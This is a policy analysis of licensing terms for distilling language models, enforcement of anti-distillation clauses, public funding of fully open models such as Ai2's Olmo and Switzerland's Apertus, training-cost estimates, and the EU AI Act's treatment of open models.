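The table covers students trained only on a teacher's outputs. A student that starts from the teacher's weights must also meet the conditions on those weights. Where terms have changed between releases, the rows list specific versions.

| Terms | May developers train other models on outputs? | May they sell the student? | What passes to the student? | Prohibited uses |
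|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 to Llama 4 | Yes | Yes | A name beginning with "Llama" | Meta's acceptable use policy |
| Muse Model License (Muse Spark Open) | Unclear | Unclear | Possibly the badge, revenue limit and use policy | Meta's use policy |
| Apache 2.0 (OpenAI's gpt-oss, Qwen3, Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer) | Yes | Yes | Nothing | None in the license |
| MIT (DeepSeek-R1) | Yes | Yes | Nothing | None |
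| Modified MIT (Kimi K2) | Yes | Yes | Possibly a duty to display "Kimi K2" in very large products | None |
| Gemma Terms of Use (Gemma 3) | Yes | Yes | Google's use restrictions, if the student imitates Gemma | Google's prohibited use policy |
| NVIDIA Open Model License (2025 Nemotron models) | Yes | Yes | Nothing stated | Removing safety guardrails without a suitable replacement |
| OpenAI service terms | Not competing models; business customers may train in-house classifiers | Not if it competes | Nothing stated | OpenAI's usage policies |
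| Anthropic commercial terms | Not competing models, unless Anthropic approves | Not if it competes | Nothing stated | Anthropic's usage policy |
| Google's Gemini API terms | Not competing models | Not if it competes | Nothing stated | Google's prohibited use policy |

Apache 2.0 and the MIT License don't mention outputs, so they permit distillation by default. The three closed providers rely on the word "compete", which is hard to define when the provider sells a general-purpose model. A student model that sorts insurance claims probably doesn't compete with ChatGPT, but one that answers policyholders' questions might.

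License terms that cover student models also need to define what counts as one. Kimi K2's license is the MIT License with a single added requirement that commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name. In *A new kind of badgeware license?*, Duan (2025) asked whether the requirement would apply to a developer who used Kimi only to clean a dataset and then trained a model on it, a question the license doesn't settle.

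Gemma 3's terms use the developer's purpose as the test. A student model counts as a derivative if its developer transferred patterns from Gemma's outputs to make it perform similarly. MG-BY-SA, a license on the National University of Singapore's website, takes a similar approach and gives "distillation methods or synthetic data generation techniques" as examples. By that standard, using the teacher model to clean a dataset probably wouldn't count, while training on 800,000 of its worked solutions would. Training on a dataset in which one example in ten came from the teacher would be open to dispute.

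### Enforcing a restriction

Copyright gives these terms little support because neither weights nor outputs clearly qualify for it. Sokhansanj argues that extending copyright to outputs would be bad policy, because it would let AI companies control later uses of text they did not write. He also thinks patents are poorly suited to the purpose, since distilling a model doesn't in itself copy a patented implementation. The terms therefore rest mainly on contract law. In *Towards a Balanced Framework of AI Distillation*, Guan rates contract claims as strong but limited by jurisdiction and by privity, the rule that a contract binds only the parties to it.

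Privity matters for open-weight models because other companies host them. Together AI and Fireworks AI, for instance, sell access to Muse Spark Open. A developer who queries the model there accepts the host's terms and may never see Meta's unless the host passes them on. A contributor to *Distillation and OSS Licensing* thought that people who download the weights with the license may take on its duties, while someone who only queries the model through an API may never have seen the license.

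Accepting anti-distillation terms can also have consequences outside contract law. Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* warns developers that doing so can turn reverse engineering, which trade secret law normally permits, into misappropriation.

Meta's remedies look weak even against someone who accepted the license. If a licensee breaches the Llama 3.1 license, Meta can terminate it, and the licensee must then delete the Llama Materials. Those materials probably don't include a student model trained on outputs, and another clause gives licensees ownership of the derivative works they make. Meta could claim damages, but it would have trouble proving a loss on a model it gives away. It might do better under the Muse license, because a court could base damages on whatever Meta charges larger companies for a separate agreement.

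Courts have not yet decided whether a developer can ban training on its model's outputs. Sokhansanj mentions one recent lawsuit that included a trade secret claim over jailbreaking (using prompts to get a model to ignore its rules), but the parties settled before the court reached the merits. He treats *Compulife Software v. Newman*, in which a federal appeals court allowed a trade secret claim over the mass scraping of life insurance quotes from a website, as the outer limit of the trade secret argument. He doubts that the court's reasoning covers distillation, because the quotes came from a proprietary database and the case also involved alleged code copying.

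Breaking a provider's terms usually isn't hacking either. Since *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021, liability under the federal anti-hacking statute has depended on whether people entered a part of a system that was closed to them, not on why they used it. Opening false accounts after a provider has cut off access is more likely to break that law, and American companies have accused Chinese developers of using such accounts. Restrictive terms also carry some antitrust risk for the provider, though Guan notes that nobody knows at what point they become unlawful exclusion.

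A developer who sues must also prove that the distillation happened. The MG-BY-SA license was meant to keep student models under the same license as their teacher. Its drafter withdrew it from review by the Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. The drafter explained in the mailing-list thread *Output derivatives clause* that there was "no reliable way to verify whether distillation has actually occurred". A revised version, posted later under the same title, requires student models to carry a notice naming their teacher's license. The notice helps with honest developers, but the drafter concedes that the license does not meet the open-source definition.

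All this suggests that restrictions on outputs are weak. Lambert says that almost nobody complied with Meta's earlier badge requirement, and he expects many developers to ignore the Muse license while Meta pursues only egregious violations. The terms on closed models haven't stopped American companies from distilling them either. Sokhansanj recounts that Elon Musk, testifying in *Musk v. Altman*, acknowledged that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and said that AI companies generally do this to one another.

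But a term can change behavior even if it is never tested in court, because law-abiding firms tend to avoid the risk, as Thinking Machines may have done when it chose Kimi. A weak restriction therefore mainly burdens the people who obey it, while a foreign company with no assets in the United States can ignore an American contract fairly safely. This is a bad result for a public program, because the universities, agencies and small firms it is meant to help are among the most likely to comply.

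A better argument for restrictions, made by MG-BY-SA's drafter, is that large-scale distillation could make companies less willing to release open models. This concern matters less where the public has paid for the training.

### Writing a clear right to distill

Short of a statute that overrides private terms, a government can secure a clear right to distill only for models it funds or bargains for. It could simply require Apache 2.0 or the MIT License, and most developers would be satisfied. Lawyers who want more than silence about outputs would need an express grant, for example:

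> Anyone may use the model, including its outputs, token probabilities and internal states, to train other models, and may use, change, share and sell those models. Training on this material does not by itself make another model subject to this license.

Without the second sentence, a student model might inherit a naming rule or a use policy through an undefined phrase such as "derivative works". The grant should be irrevocable and include a public promise by the developer not to sue over distillation under copyright, trade secret law or any similar right. That promise would protect people who got the outputs second-hand and never accepted the license.

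The agreement between the funder and the developer should include other duties. If the developer sells access to the model, it should have to allow distillation through that service too. Otherwise, customers who can't afford to run the model themselves will face the usual ban. The developer should also name any teacher models it used and confirm that it had the right to use their outputs. Guan proposes a similar disclosure for every distilled model before its commercial release. The agreement should also fix the license for later versions, given how often Meta has changed its terms.

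Some standard clauses would cause problems for public bodies and should be removed. The Llama 3.1 license, as reproduced in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*, requires licensees to indemnify Meta against third-party claims over their use of the model and to resolve all disputes in California's courts. It also ends the license of anyone who sues claiming that Llama or its outputs infringe their intellectual property, so a public broadcaster that used Llama could not bring such a claim over its archive without losing its license.

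Whether to prohibit harmful uses is a harder decision. The Open Source Initiative does not accept licenses that do so. Its *ATO 2026* (2026) summarizes its Open Source AI Definition as covering systems that users are free to use, study, modify and share. Under the definition, users may use a system for any purpose without asking permission. The definition also calls for the code, the weights and detailed information about the training data, so R1 does not meet it even though its license is acceptable.

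The objection to use restrictions is partly practical. Developers combine components from many sources, and if each came with its own list of prohibited uses, they would need a lawyer to tell them what the combination allowed. The company that wrote the list would also be the first to interpret it. Under Meta's ban on military use, for example, a university with a defense grant for battlefield medicine would have to ask Meta whether its work was allowed or risk violating the license.

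Supporters of restrictions can reply that distillation becomes an easy way around the restrictions if they don't also apply to students. Somebody barred from using the teacher for covert surveillance could train a student on its answers and use that instead. Gemma 3's terms address this by requiring developers to impose Google's restrictions on whoever receives the student. But people who intend serious harm are the least likely to obey a license, and a funder could rarely prove which teacher a student came from. The restrictions would also apply to every harmless student and to later models distilled from it. Criminal law already covers fraud and the building of illegal weapons, and it applies even to people who have never accepted a license.

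A funder that wants a clear right to distill would do better to leave use restrictions off student models and address dangerous capabilities before release, while it can still withhold the weights. If legislators insist on restrictions, the license can state that they apply only to the teacher's weights. The license would still not meet the Open Source Initiative's standard, but a hospital that trained a student model on the teacher's answers would know that the restrictions did not apply to that model.

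## The US National Science Foundation's funding of Ai2's open models

In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency, awarded $75 million to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the Seattle nonprofit that develops the Olmo models, for fully open AI models. The chipmaker Nvidia added $77 million. The five-year project, Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI), is the main American example of public funding for open language models.

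### The award and its terms

NSF paid its share through its Mid-Scale Research Infrastructure program, which covers projects too large for an ordinary research grant and too small for a national facility. In effect, the agency is funding the models as shared scientific equipment. It wants them trained on scientific data and literature so they can help researchers analyze papers, write code and discover materials. Ai2 (2025) named University of Washington professor Noah Smith as the project's leader. The award also supports teams at that university and at the universities of Hawaii at Hilo, New Hampshire and New Mexico. It is a cooperative agreement, which keeps a federal agency more closely involved than a grant would.

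In its announcement, NSF promises "a fully open suite of advanced AI models" but doesn't name a license, a release schedule or a minimum level of capability. Ai2's existing practice covers most of these points. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a release that includes the weights, training data, code, logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. The weights carry the Apache 2.0 license, so anyone may distill the model and sell the result. NSF could leave these terms out because it chose a developer that already published everything. An agency that funded a company with shareholders would need to put them in the contract.

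In May 2026, Ai2 switched on the project's computing cluster, which uses Nvidia's B300 systems. The cloud company Cirrascale manages it. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) gives no chip count and emphasizes shared use over "raw scale". It also makes an economic argument for full openness. Ai2 estimates that exploratory work sometimes takes up 82 percent of a training effort, leaving 18 percent for the final model. A developer that releases only weights keeps most of the lessons from that work to itself, so other laboratories spend money relearning them. The estimate comes from Ai2's internal research and may not hold elsewhere, but the argument applies whenever exploratory work takes up a large share of the effort.

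### Olmo 3 and its successors

Ai2's *NSF OMAI* lists Olmo 3, released in November 2025, among the project's results. The award was only partly responsible for the model. Ai2 trained it on 1,024 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, months before the new cluster came online, and had hoped to release it by that June or July, according to Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, worked on Olmo at Ai2 until 2026. The project's other results include Molmo 2, which interprets video; a family of coding agents; and Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-weight model whose design sometimes needs only half as much training data.

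The largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights. Ai2 updated its reasoning version in December 2025, after another 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 chips. Ettinger and colleagues compared the updated model with others under the same test settings. In the table, MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam and IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions. K2-V2 is another fully open model, and the last row shows the larger Qwen student that DeepSeek distilled from R1.

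| Model | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v3 | GPQA | MMLU | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 78.1 | 83.3 | about 57 | 86.4 | 68.1 |
| Olmo 2 32B | 0.9 | 10.6 | 36.4 | 77.1 | 36.4 |
| K2-V2 70B | 70.3 | 78.4 | 64.0 | 88.4 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 70.9 | 90.2 | 67.3 | 88.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 78.8 | 84.8 | 67.4 | 90.1 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek's Qwen 32B student | 56.3 | 79.5 | 61.8 | 88.0 | 23.8 |

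Olmo matches the best model of its size in competition mathematics and follows instructions better than any other model of its size. It trails Qwen3 by about 10 points on GPQA's graduate science questions, a weakness that matters in a project meant to serve scientists. Ai2 saw a similar knowledge gap between its 7-billion-weight model and Qwen's small models, and attributes it mainly to Alibaba having distilled the small models from its largest one. Ai2 has no large model of its own to distill. If that explanation is right, a public program that pays only for mid-sized models will keep trailing companies that first train a large model and distill from it.

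The comparison also covers only models from 2025. Olmo scored 78 percent on AIME, well below the scores above 94 percent that Inkling and its open-weight rivals reached on the 2026 contest, though the problems were different. Size accounts for much of the difference. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) puts Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion weights, almost 90 times as many as Olmo has. Lambert, who had good reason to judge the Olmo models favorably, described them as "far from the frontier in performance", even compared with others of their size.

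Ai2's newest base models are smaller still. *Introducing Olmicro*, from November 30, 2026, presents five, with between 275 million and 2.7 billion weights. The largest took about a week to pretrain on 128 B300 chips. It averages 56.5 on Ai2's own set of tests, close to the 56.7 of SmolLM3, a slightly larger model that trained on more than twice as much text. Ai2 also published 1,707 checkpoints, so a researcher can find the point in training where a skill appears, or restart from there with different data. The models are meant for studying how language models learn and would be poor choices as teachers for a commercial product.

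A laboratory that wants to distill may get more from Olmo 3's data than from its weights. The fine-tuning set for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model has about 2.25 million examples, many with full chains of reasoning. A university can train a student model on these examples without paying to run a teacher model. DeepSeek released the models it distilled from R1, but not the 800,000 samples it used to train them.

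### Whose outputs trained Olmo

Those chains of reasoning came from other developers' models. Ettinger and colleagues generated many of the mathematics and coding answers with QwQ-32B, Alibaba's reasoning model, and the chat and safety answers with DeepSeek's R1. Some of the chat prompts came from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, but the team generated new answers to them with R1. Ai2 discarded examples with non-commercial or unclear licenses.

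This gives Olmo's users a fairly secure legal position, because QwQ-32B is under Apache 2.0 and R1 under the MIT License. The doubt concerns GPT-4.1, a closed OpenAI model that wrote tests for one set of Python problems. QwQ wrote up to 16 answers to each prompt in that set, and Ai2 kept those that passed. The set makes up about a fifth of the 2.25 million examples. This raises the question of whether filtering another model's answers breaks OpenAI's ban on developing competing models, which is much the same question that Duan raised about cleaning a dataset with Kimi.

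If OpenAI objected, its contract claim would be against Ai2, which held the account, not people who download Olmo. Damages would also be hard to estimate, because GPT-4.1 contributed tests and none of the reasoning that Olmo learned to imitate. A funder could still easily remove the doubt by requiring grantees to use open-weight models for this kind of work too.

The political position is more awkward. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, presented the award as a way to ensure that America has the leading open models, but the project's best-known language model learned to reason largely from two Chinese models. Ai2 removed reasoning chains that contained too many Chinese characters or "Chinese political values". It publishes the data and links to its filtering scripts, so outsiders can check what it removed. A rule against foreign teacher models would have left Ai2 with weaker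 ones or with closed American models whose terms forbid using them this way.

### Whether $152 million can buy a frontier model

Ettinger and colleagues report that the 32-billion-weight reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that is

1,024 × 56 × 24 × $2 ≈ $2.75 million.

This covers the final training, including some repeated runs to choose settings, but not the research behind the recipe. If that research took 82 percent of the effort, the whole project would have cost about $15 million in computing. The award could pay for ten such projects if none of it went to salaries.

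In July 2025, Lambert called for a much larger project, a fully open model on the scale of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 within two years. Interconnects' *The American DeepSeek Project* puts the cost at $100 million to $500 million, mostly for computing. A month later, he launched the ATOM (American Truly Open Models) Project in a personal capacity. Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models* recommends at least one American laboratory, and preferably several, with more than 10,000 leading GPUs, the chips that train AI models. Lambert estimated that access to 10,000 GPUs would cost at least $100 million, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Initiative Seeks AI Lab to Build 'American Truly Open Models' (ATOM)*. ATOM's early signatories included the chief strategy officer of OpenAI and a research director at Nvidia.

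The proposal calls for concentrating computing power because one large training run needs thousands of chips working together, with enough left over to test ideas at the same time. Ten universities with 1,000 GPUs each would produce ten mid-sized models. ATOM therefore treats the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which spreads computing time across many researchers, as useful but insufficient. It recommends several centers so that one failed run doesn't end the effort and the groups can learn from one another.

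The table applies Ai2's price of $2 per chip-hour to both plans.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| OMAI, average year | $152 million ÷ 5 | $30 million |
| One ATOM cluster for a year | 10,000 × 8,760 hours × $2 | $175 million |
| Three ATOM clusters for a year | 3 × $175 million | $526 million |

OMAI's average annual budget would cover renting about 1,700 H100s continuously. The whole award would run one ATOM cluster for a little over ten months. Lambert's $100 million would run it for about seven, which is consistent with his giving that sum as a minimum. Buying the machines instead of renting them would change these figures, and newer chips do more computation per dollar. But frontier developers can buy newer chips too, so better hardware alone doesn't close the gap.

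If exploratory work takes 82 percent of the computing, the award can support a final training run costing 18 percent of $152 million, or about $27 million. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million, which implies a total of about $31 million with research included, so the award could cover a model of that size. Toner estimated the cost of training a leading model in 2026 at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. A final run of $100 million would imply a total of about $556 million, nearly four times the award. Frontier developers may spend a smaller share on exploration, but even if they spent nothing on it, that run would use two-thirds of the five-year award.

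The NSF award is too small to train a frontier model at 2026 prices. It could pay for a fully open model of roughly early-2025 quality, Lambert's stated goal for 2027, but only if Ai2 gave up much of the work on video, scientific tools and small research models that NSF is also funding. In October 2026, Ai2 released software for training large mixture-of-experts models, which would be a sensible first step toward a bigger Olmo. DeepSeek and Moonshot use this design, in which only part of the model processes each token.

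The US government may already have enough chips elsewhere. Argonne National Laboratory has described two Energy Department supercomputers planned with Nvidia and Oracle. Equinox would have 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, and Solstice would have 100,000. A tenth of Solstice would meet ATOM's minimum for one laboratory without any new construction, but other scientists would lose that computing time.

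### The AI Action Plan and the Genesis Mission

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, strongly endorsed open models. The relevant section, reproduced in Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*, calls for "leading open models founded on American values" and argues that open models could become global standards in business and research. It gives three practical reasons: startups can avoid depending on one supplier, organizations can keep sensitive data in-house, and academics need weights and training data for rigorous experiments.

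The recommended actions are more modest. The plan proposes a better financial market for computing power, so that a startup or university could buy time on large clusters without a long contract. It also calls for expanding the national research resource, partly through deals with technology companies, and publishing a new federal research strategy. The Commerce Department would encourage small businesses to adopt open models. Releasing a model remains "fundamentally up to the developer". The section sets aside no money for training a model and doesn't mention licenses or distillation.

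NSF announced OMAI three weeks later as part of implementing the plan. The project was probably well under way by then, because its award number, 2413244, begins with the two digits NSF gives to proposals from fiscal year 2024, before this administration took office. The plan gave the award political backing, but the award is weak evidence that the plan produces new funding for open models.

Much more money is going into the Genesis Mission, a federal program to use AI in science that President Trump launched in November 2025. In July 2026, the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) set out commitments from more than 15 agencies. NSF's $75 million for OMAI equals 1.5 percent of $5 billion. The announcement promises researchers shared data, computing and AI tools, but states no requirement to publish weights or permit distillation.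 Individual agencies could still add such requirements to their own awards.

A blanket release requirement would be a mistake. One Genesis project will train models on veterans' health records and genetic data, which a published model might partly reveal, and another concerns nuclear weapons components. A model that predicts wear on bridges raises neither problem. Agencies could make release the default and require a written reason for each exception. Renting one ATOM cluster for a year would take about 3.5 percent of the $5 billion, so the obstacle to a large open model is priorities more than money.

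### The case for a publicly run developer

Ai2 is a private nonprofit with a federal award. A publicly run developer would go further, with a permanent budget, its own large cluster and a legal duty to publish. Its main advantage would be reliability, since a company can stop releasing weights whenever its strategy changes, and Meta has repeatedly rewritten its license to suit its business. A public laboratory would also have no customers to lose to models distilled from its own.

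It could also publish what companies usually withhold. James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, argues that researchers can't study how training data shapes a model's cultural assumptions if they have only the weights. According to Stanford HAI, he also thinks universities should build leading-edge systems because they can commit to work that outlasts a product cycle and has no obvious path to revenue. These are reasons to publicly fund fully open models. Such models don't have to beat every commercial one, but they must be large enough to show the behavior that scientists want to explain.

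The Open Forum for AI, a broader coalition of universities and nonprofits led by Carnegie Mellon University, made a related appeal in September 2026. It called for more "focus, investment, and collaboration" to speed up the development of American open models. Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) backs the statement on the grounds that open models increase competition by lowering costs and giving users local control. The forum wants industry, academia and government to work together in new ways, which could mean a public laboratory, but also more awards like OMAI or federal help for private developers.

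Cost is the obvious objection. When chief executive Ali Farhadi left in March 2026, Ai2's board chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". He questioned whether philanthropic money was best spent on keeping pace with technology giants. In Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, Lambert put Ai2's budget at around $100 million, which he said was enough to train "decent models", but he could already see them slipping behind. A government has more money than a charity, but it would have to pay again for every generation of models.

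Keeping staff may be harder than finding money. GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its superintelligence team* reported that at least ten people, including the core of the Olmo team, had left Ai2 for Microsoft by May 2026. Six of them are among the 30 people listed first on the Olmo 3 paper, as is Lambert, who left separately. Hanna Hajishirzi, one of OMAI's lead investigators, also joined Microsoft but planned to keep her university post, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers*. Microsoft hired these researchers even though it has argued that open weights create rivalry among model developers. Smith still leads OMAI, Ai2 says its mission is unchanged, and published code and logs preserve some of what the departing researchers knew. But a federal laboratory paying civil-service salaries would face the same competition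 for staff with less freedom to respond.

Political control worries even some supporters of open models. The Action Plan calls for models founded on American values, and in a state laboratory, political appointees could decide what those values are. Dean Ball, a policy writer who discussed the subject with Lambert in March 2026, expects governments to seek control over advanced AI, both for legitimate security reasons and for bad ones. He regards open weights as an "insurance policy" against such control. Lambert doubted that the government could build an open alternative through a Manhattan Project-style program and said he wouldn't advocate one.

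Ball's argument supports public funding more than public management. Officials can influence how a model is trained, but once a laboratory has published the weights under an irrevocable license, officials can't withdraw them from people who displease the government. Published data would help outsiders detect a political slant, and anyone with enough computing power could retrain the model without that slant. An arm's-length award to a nonprofit adds some protection, though the agency can decline to renew it.

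The remaining objection is that private firms already release weights. This objection was weaker in August 2025, when, according to ATOM, the United States was relying on Meta alone against at least five Chinese laboratories. Since then, Thinking Machines has released Inkling and Meta has released Muse Spark Open, both far larger than anything from Ai2. If a government only wants a strong American model to download, training another one may duplicate work that investors already fund.

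Those releases leave two gaps. Muse Spark Open's license makes it unclear whether developers may train on its outputs, and Inkling came without the complete training data that Landay's research would need. A public developer with a limited budget should concentrate on filling these gaps with a model that anyone may distill and whose full training record is open. The model would need to be larger than Olmo 3 to be worth using as a teacher, but it wouldn't need to match the year's best closed model.

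## Switzerland's Apertus and the European Union's rules for open models

Switzerland already has something close to the public developer that some Americans want. In September 2025, two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released Apertus, a fully open language model with 8-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight versions. They designed it to comply with the data rules in the European Union's AI Act, which apply to anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever they are based.

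### Training data and cost

In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report training both sizes from scratch on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40 percent of the data in languages other than English. The main run for the larger model took around 6 million chip-hours on Alps, the CSCS supercomputer, under a grant of computing time. At the $2 an hour used above for Olmo, that would cost about $12 million, not counting salaries, failed runs or downtime.

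The Apertus team took unusual care over copyright. Website owners can tell AI crawlers to stay away through a file called robots.txt, but developers who check it usually do so only when they collect a page, so a later objection doesn't affect copies they already have. The Apertus team ranked web domains by how much text they supplied and checked the robots.txt files of the top million in English and the top million in other languages as of January 2025. It then deleted everything those files blocked, including copies dating back to 2013. This removed about 8 percent of the English tokens and 4 percent of the rest. The team kept sites whose robots.txt file it could not retrieve. It also skipped a small share of tokens when computing the training loss, which makes it harder for a model to learn a passage word for word.

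To remove personal data from the training data, the Apertus team replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers. Software can find these because they have a fixed format, unlike names or medical histories. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it also cannot remove a person's data from copies that others hold. Swiss AI therefore promises in its model card a filter that would delete personal data from the model's output, and advises users to download a new version of the filter every six months. According to the card, the filter is not yet available. Once available, it will protect people only where users install it, and a student model trained on unfiltered answers could reproduce personal data that the filter would have deleted.

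In a test on a partly trained 8-billion-weight model, removing fine-tuning data with restrictive or unclear licenses lowered average scores by about 6 percent and halved the score on one version of the MMLU knowledge exam. Hernández-Cano and colleagues accepted the lower scores for the sake of compliance.

Apertus's developers were less strict about using other models' outputs. Five models generated candidate answers for the last stage of training, and two of them were Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3. On its plain wording, Meta's naming rule would therefore require Apertus to have a name beginning with "Llama". The project had lawyers among its advisers and still ended up in this position, which suggests that such terms are easy to overlook.

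### Scores and uptake

The partners released Apertus 1.5 on July 24, 2026. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that they made it by training the original small model on 4 trillion more tokens and the large one on 2 trillion more. The new models accept images and audio and have an optional thinking mode. The project received 9 million chip-hours, worth $18 million at the same price, and the logged training runs used about 2 million of those hours. The rest had to cover fine-tuning, experiments and evaluation, so Ai2's point about the expense of exploratory work seems to apply here too.

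The table gives percentages from Xu and colleagues, with thinking switched off for every model. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and Global-MMLU covers many languages. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 are open-weight models from Google and Alibaba, each less than half the size of Apertus.

| Test | Apertus 1.0 70B | Apertus 1.5 70B | Olmo 3.1 32B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5 27B |
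|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 44.7 | 56.4 | 66.0 | 84.8 | 81.9 |
| GPQA | 28.1 | 32.1 | 35.3 | 72.1 | 61.8 |
| MATH-500 | 34.4 | 64.0 | 79.6 | 96.4 | 89.6 |
| IFEval | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.7 | 90.9 | 88.0 |
| Global-MMLU | 62.9 | 66.5 | 65.0 | 84.7 | 83.0 |
| SwitzerlandQA | 67.3 | 69.8 | 61.4 | 77.8 | 74.3 |

Apertus improved a great deal in a year but is still well behind models such as Gemma and Olmo. On GPQA it does little better than guessing, and Gemma beats it even on questions about Switzerland. Thinking mode helps, but with it on, the large Apertus still scores only 21.7 on the 2025 AIME, against 78.8 for Olmo. Apertus also gives wrong answers to about 60 percent of short factual questions on one test, slightly more than its predecessor did, which is a serious weakness in a model meant for public administration.

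Translation is the exception. On Swiss government texts, the 8-billion-weight version scores within 0.6 points of Gemma 4 31B on an automatic quality measure in all twelve language directions tested. People also use Apertus for translation in practice. The canton of Ticino runs an in-house translation service on it so that sensitive documents never reach a commercial provider, according to CSCS (2026), and a Basel news site uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts. In *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype* (2026), a Swiss AI company told Swissinfo that it often prefers Apertus for translating sensitive documents or Switzerland's national languages.

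Developers who are free to choose may still pick a model other than Apertus. Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* describes a chatbot that answers questions about the city of Zurich. Its open-source version moved to Apertus 1.5 a day after the release, while the production version moved to one of OpenAI's cheaper models. Public AI, which hosts Apertus internationally, expects Apertus 2 in "months, not years" (*With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, 2026).

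### Distilling Apertus

Anyone may distill Apertus, because its weights are licensed under Apache 2.0. Xu and colleagues say that institutions unable to train such a model can fine-tune or distill this one instead. People who download the weights from Hugging Face must also agree to a separate use policy, but people who get them from another source do not enter into that agreement.

Researchers connected with the project have already distilled Apertus using a method that requires its weights. Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization*, ran 1.7 trillion tokens of Apertus's own training data through the 8-billion-weight model once. At each position, the teacher computes a probability for about 131,000 possible next tokens, and the researchers kept the 256 largest. Storing each probability takes 4 bytes, plus 4 for the token's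 number, so one position takes 256 × 8 = 2,048 bytes. The full recording came to about 1.5 petabytes after compression. They then trained three students on it, with 0.5, 1.5 and 4 billion weights. The loss was 90 percent Kullback–Leibler divergence from the teacher and 10 percent ordinary next-token prediction.

| Step | Operations |
|---|---|
| Recording the teacher's probabilities | 1.4 × 10²² |
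| Training the 0.5-billion student | 0.2 × 10²² |
| Training the 1.5-billion student | 0.8 × 10²² |
| Training the 4-billion student | 2.0 × 10²² |
| Total | 4.4 × 10²² |

The total is about 12 percent of the compute used to train the teacher. On chips running at 40 percent of peak speed, that would take roughly 31,000 chip-hours, or $62,000, plus the cost of storing the recording.

Before fine-tuning, the largest student averaged 61.5 on six tests. Its teacher averaged 65.0, and Alibaba's Qwen3 model of the same size, which trained on about 20 times as much text, averaged 62.1. After fine-tuning for chat, the student trailed Qwen3 by more, scoring 47.3 to Qwen3's 52.1 on multilingual tests. The students are weak where the teacher is weak, in mathematics and in following instructions. Panferov and colleagues compare the students with other developers' models, so it's hard to tell how much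 of the saving came from the teacher and how much from well-filtered data. Still, a university could repeat the exercise on a modest grant and start from a better teacher.

### What the AI Act gives to open models

Article 53 of the AI Act puts four main duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model. The provider must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy that respects opt-outs, and publish a summary of the training content. The Act exempts providers of open models from the first two duties, but they must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary. Open-model providers outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there, which helps Swiss providers.

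To qualify, a provider must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, under a free and open-source license that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a license fails if it limits the model to research or non-commercial use, or restricts companies above a certain number of users. Apache 2.0 and the MIT License pass, while Llama's license fails because of its 700-million-user threshold. The Act doesn't mention a right to distill, but a license that bans training other models on the outputs restricts use, so it should fail too.

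The reward is small, though, and fully open projects benefit least because they already publish nearly everything the technical documentation would contain. It mainly helps companies that release weights but want to keep their methods private. Xu and colleagues went beyond the minimum by publishing a document based on the EU's voluntary code of practice, though they are careful not to claim that it satisfies any legal duty. The summary of training content is hard to get right. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin grades these summaries, and AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gives the general-information section only 48 out of 100 for clarity.

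In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments that would mainly delay the rules for high-risk AI systems. The proposal did not change the relief for open models or the limit on that relief.

### The 10²⁵ threshold

The relief does not extend to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes such risk when training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. At six operations per weight per token, the figure for the larger Apertus is:

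6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

Hernández-Cano and colleagues made a more detailed estimate of 6.74 × 10²⁴. Both estimates are below the Act's threshold, but the Act counts cumulative computation, so the 2 trillion tokens added for Apertus 1.5 bring the total to about 7.6 × 10²⁴. Three more updates of that size would put the 70-billion-weight model over the threshold.

In a mixture-of-experts model, only the weights that process each token count. This makes a large difference:

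| Model | Weights used per token | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | about 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |

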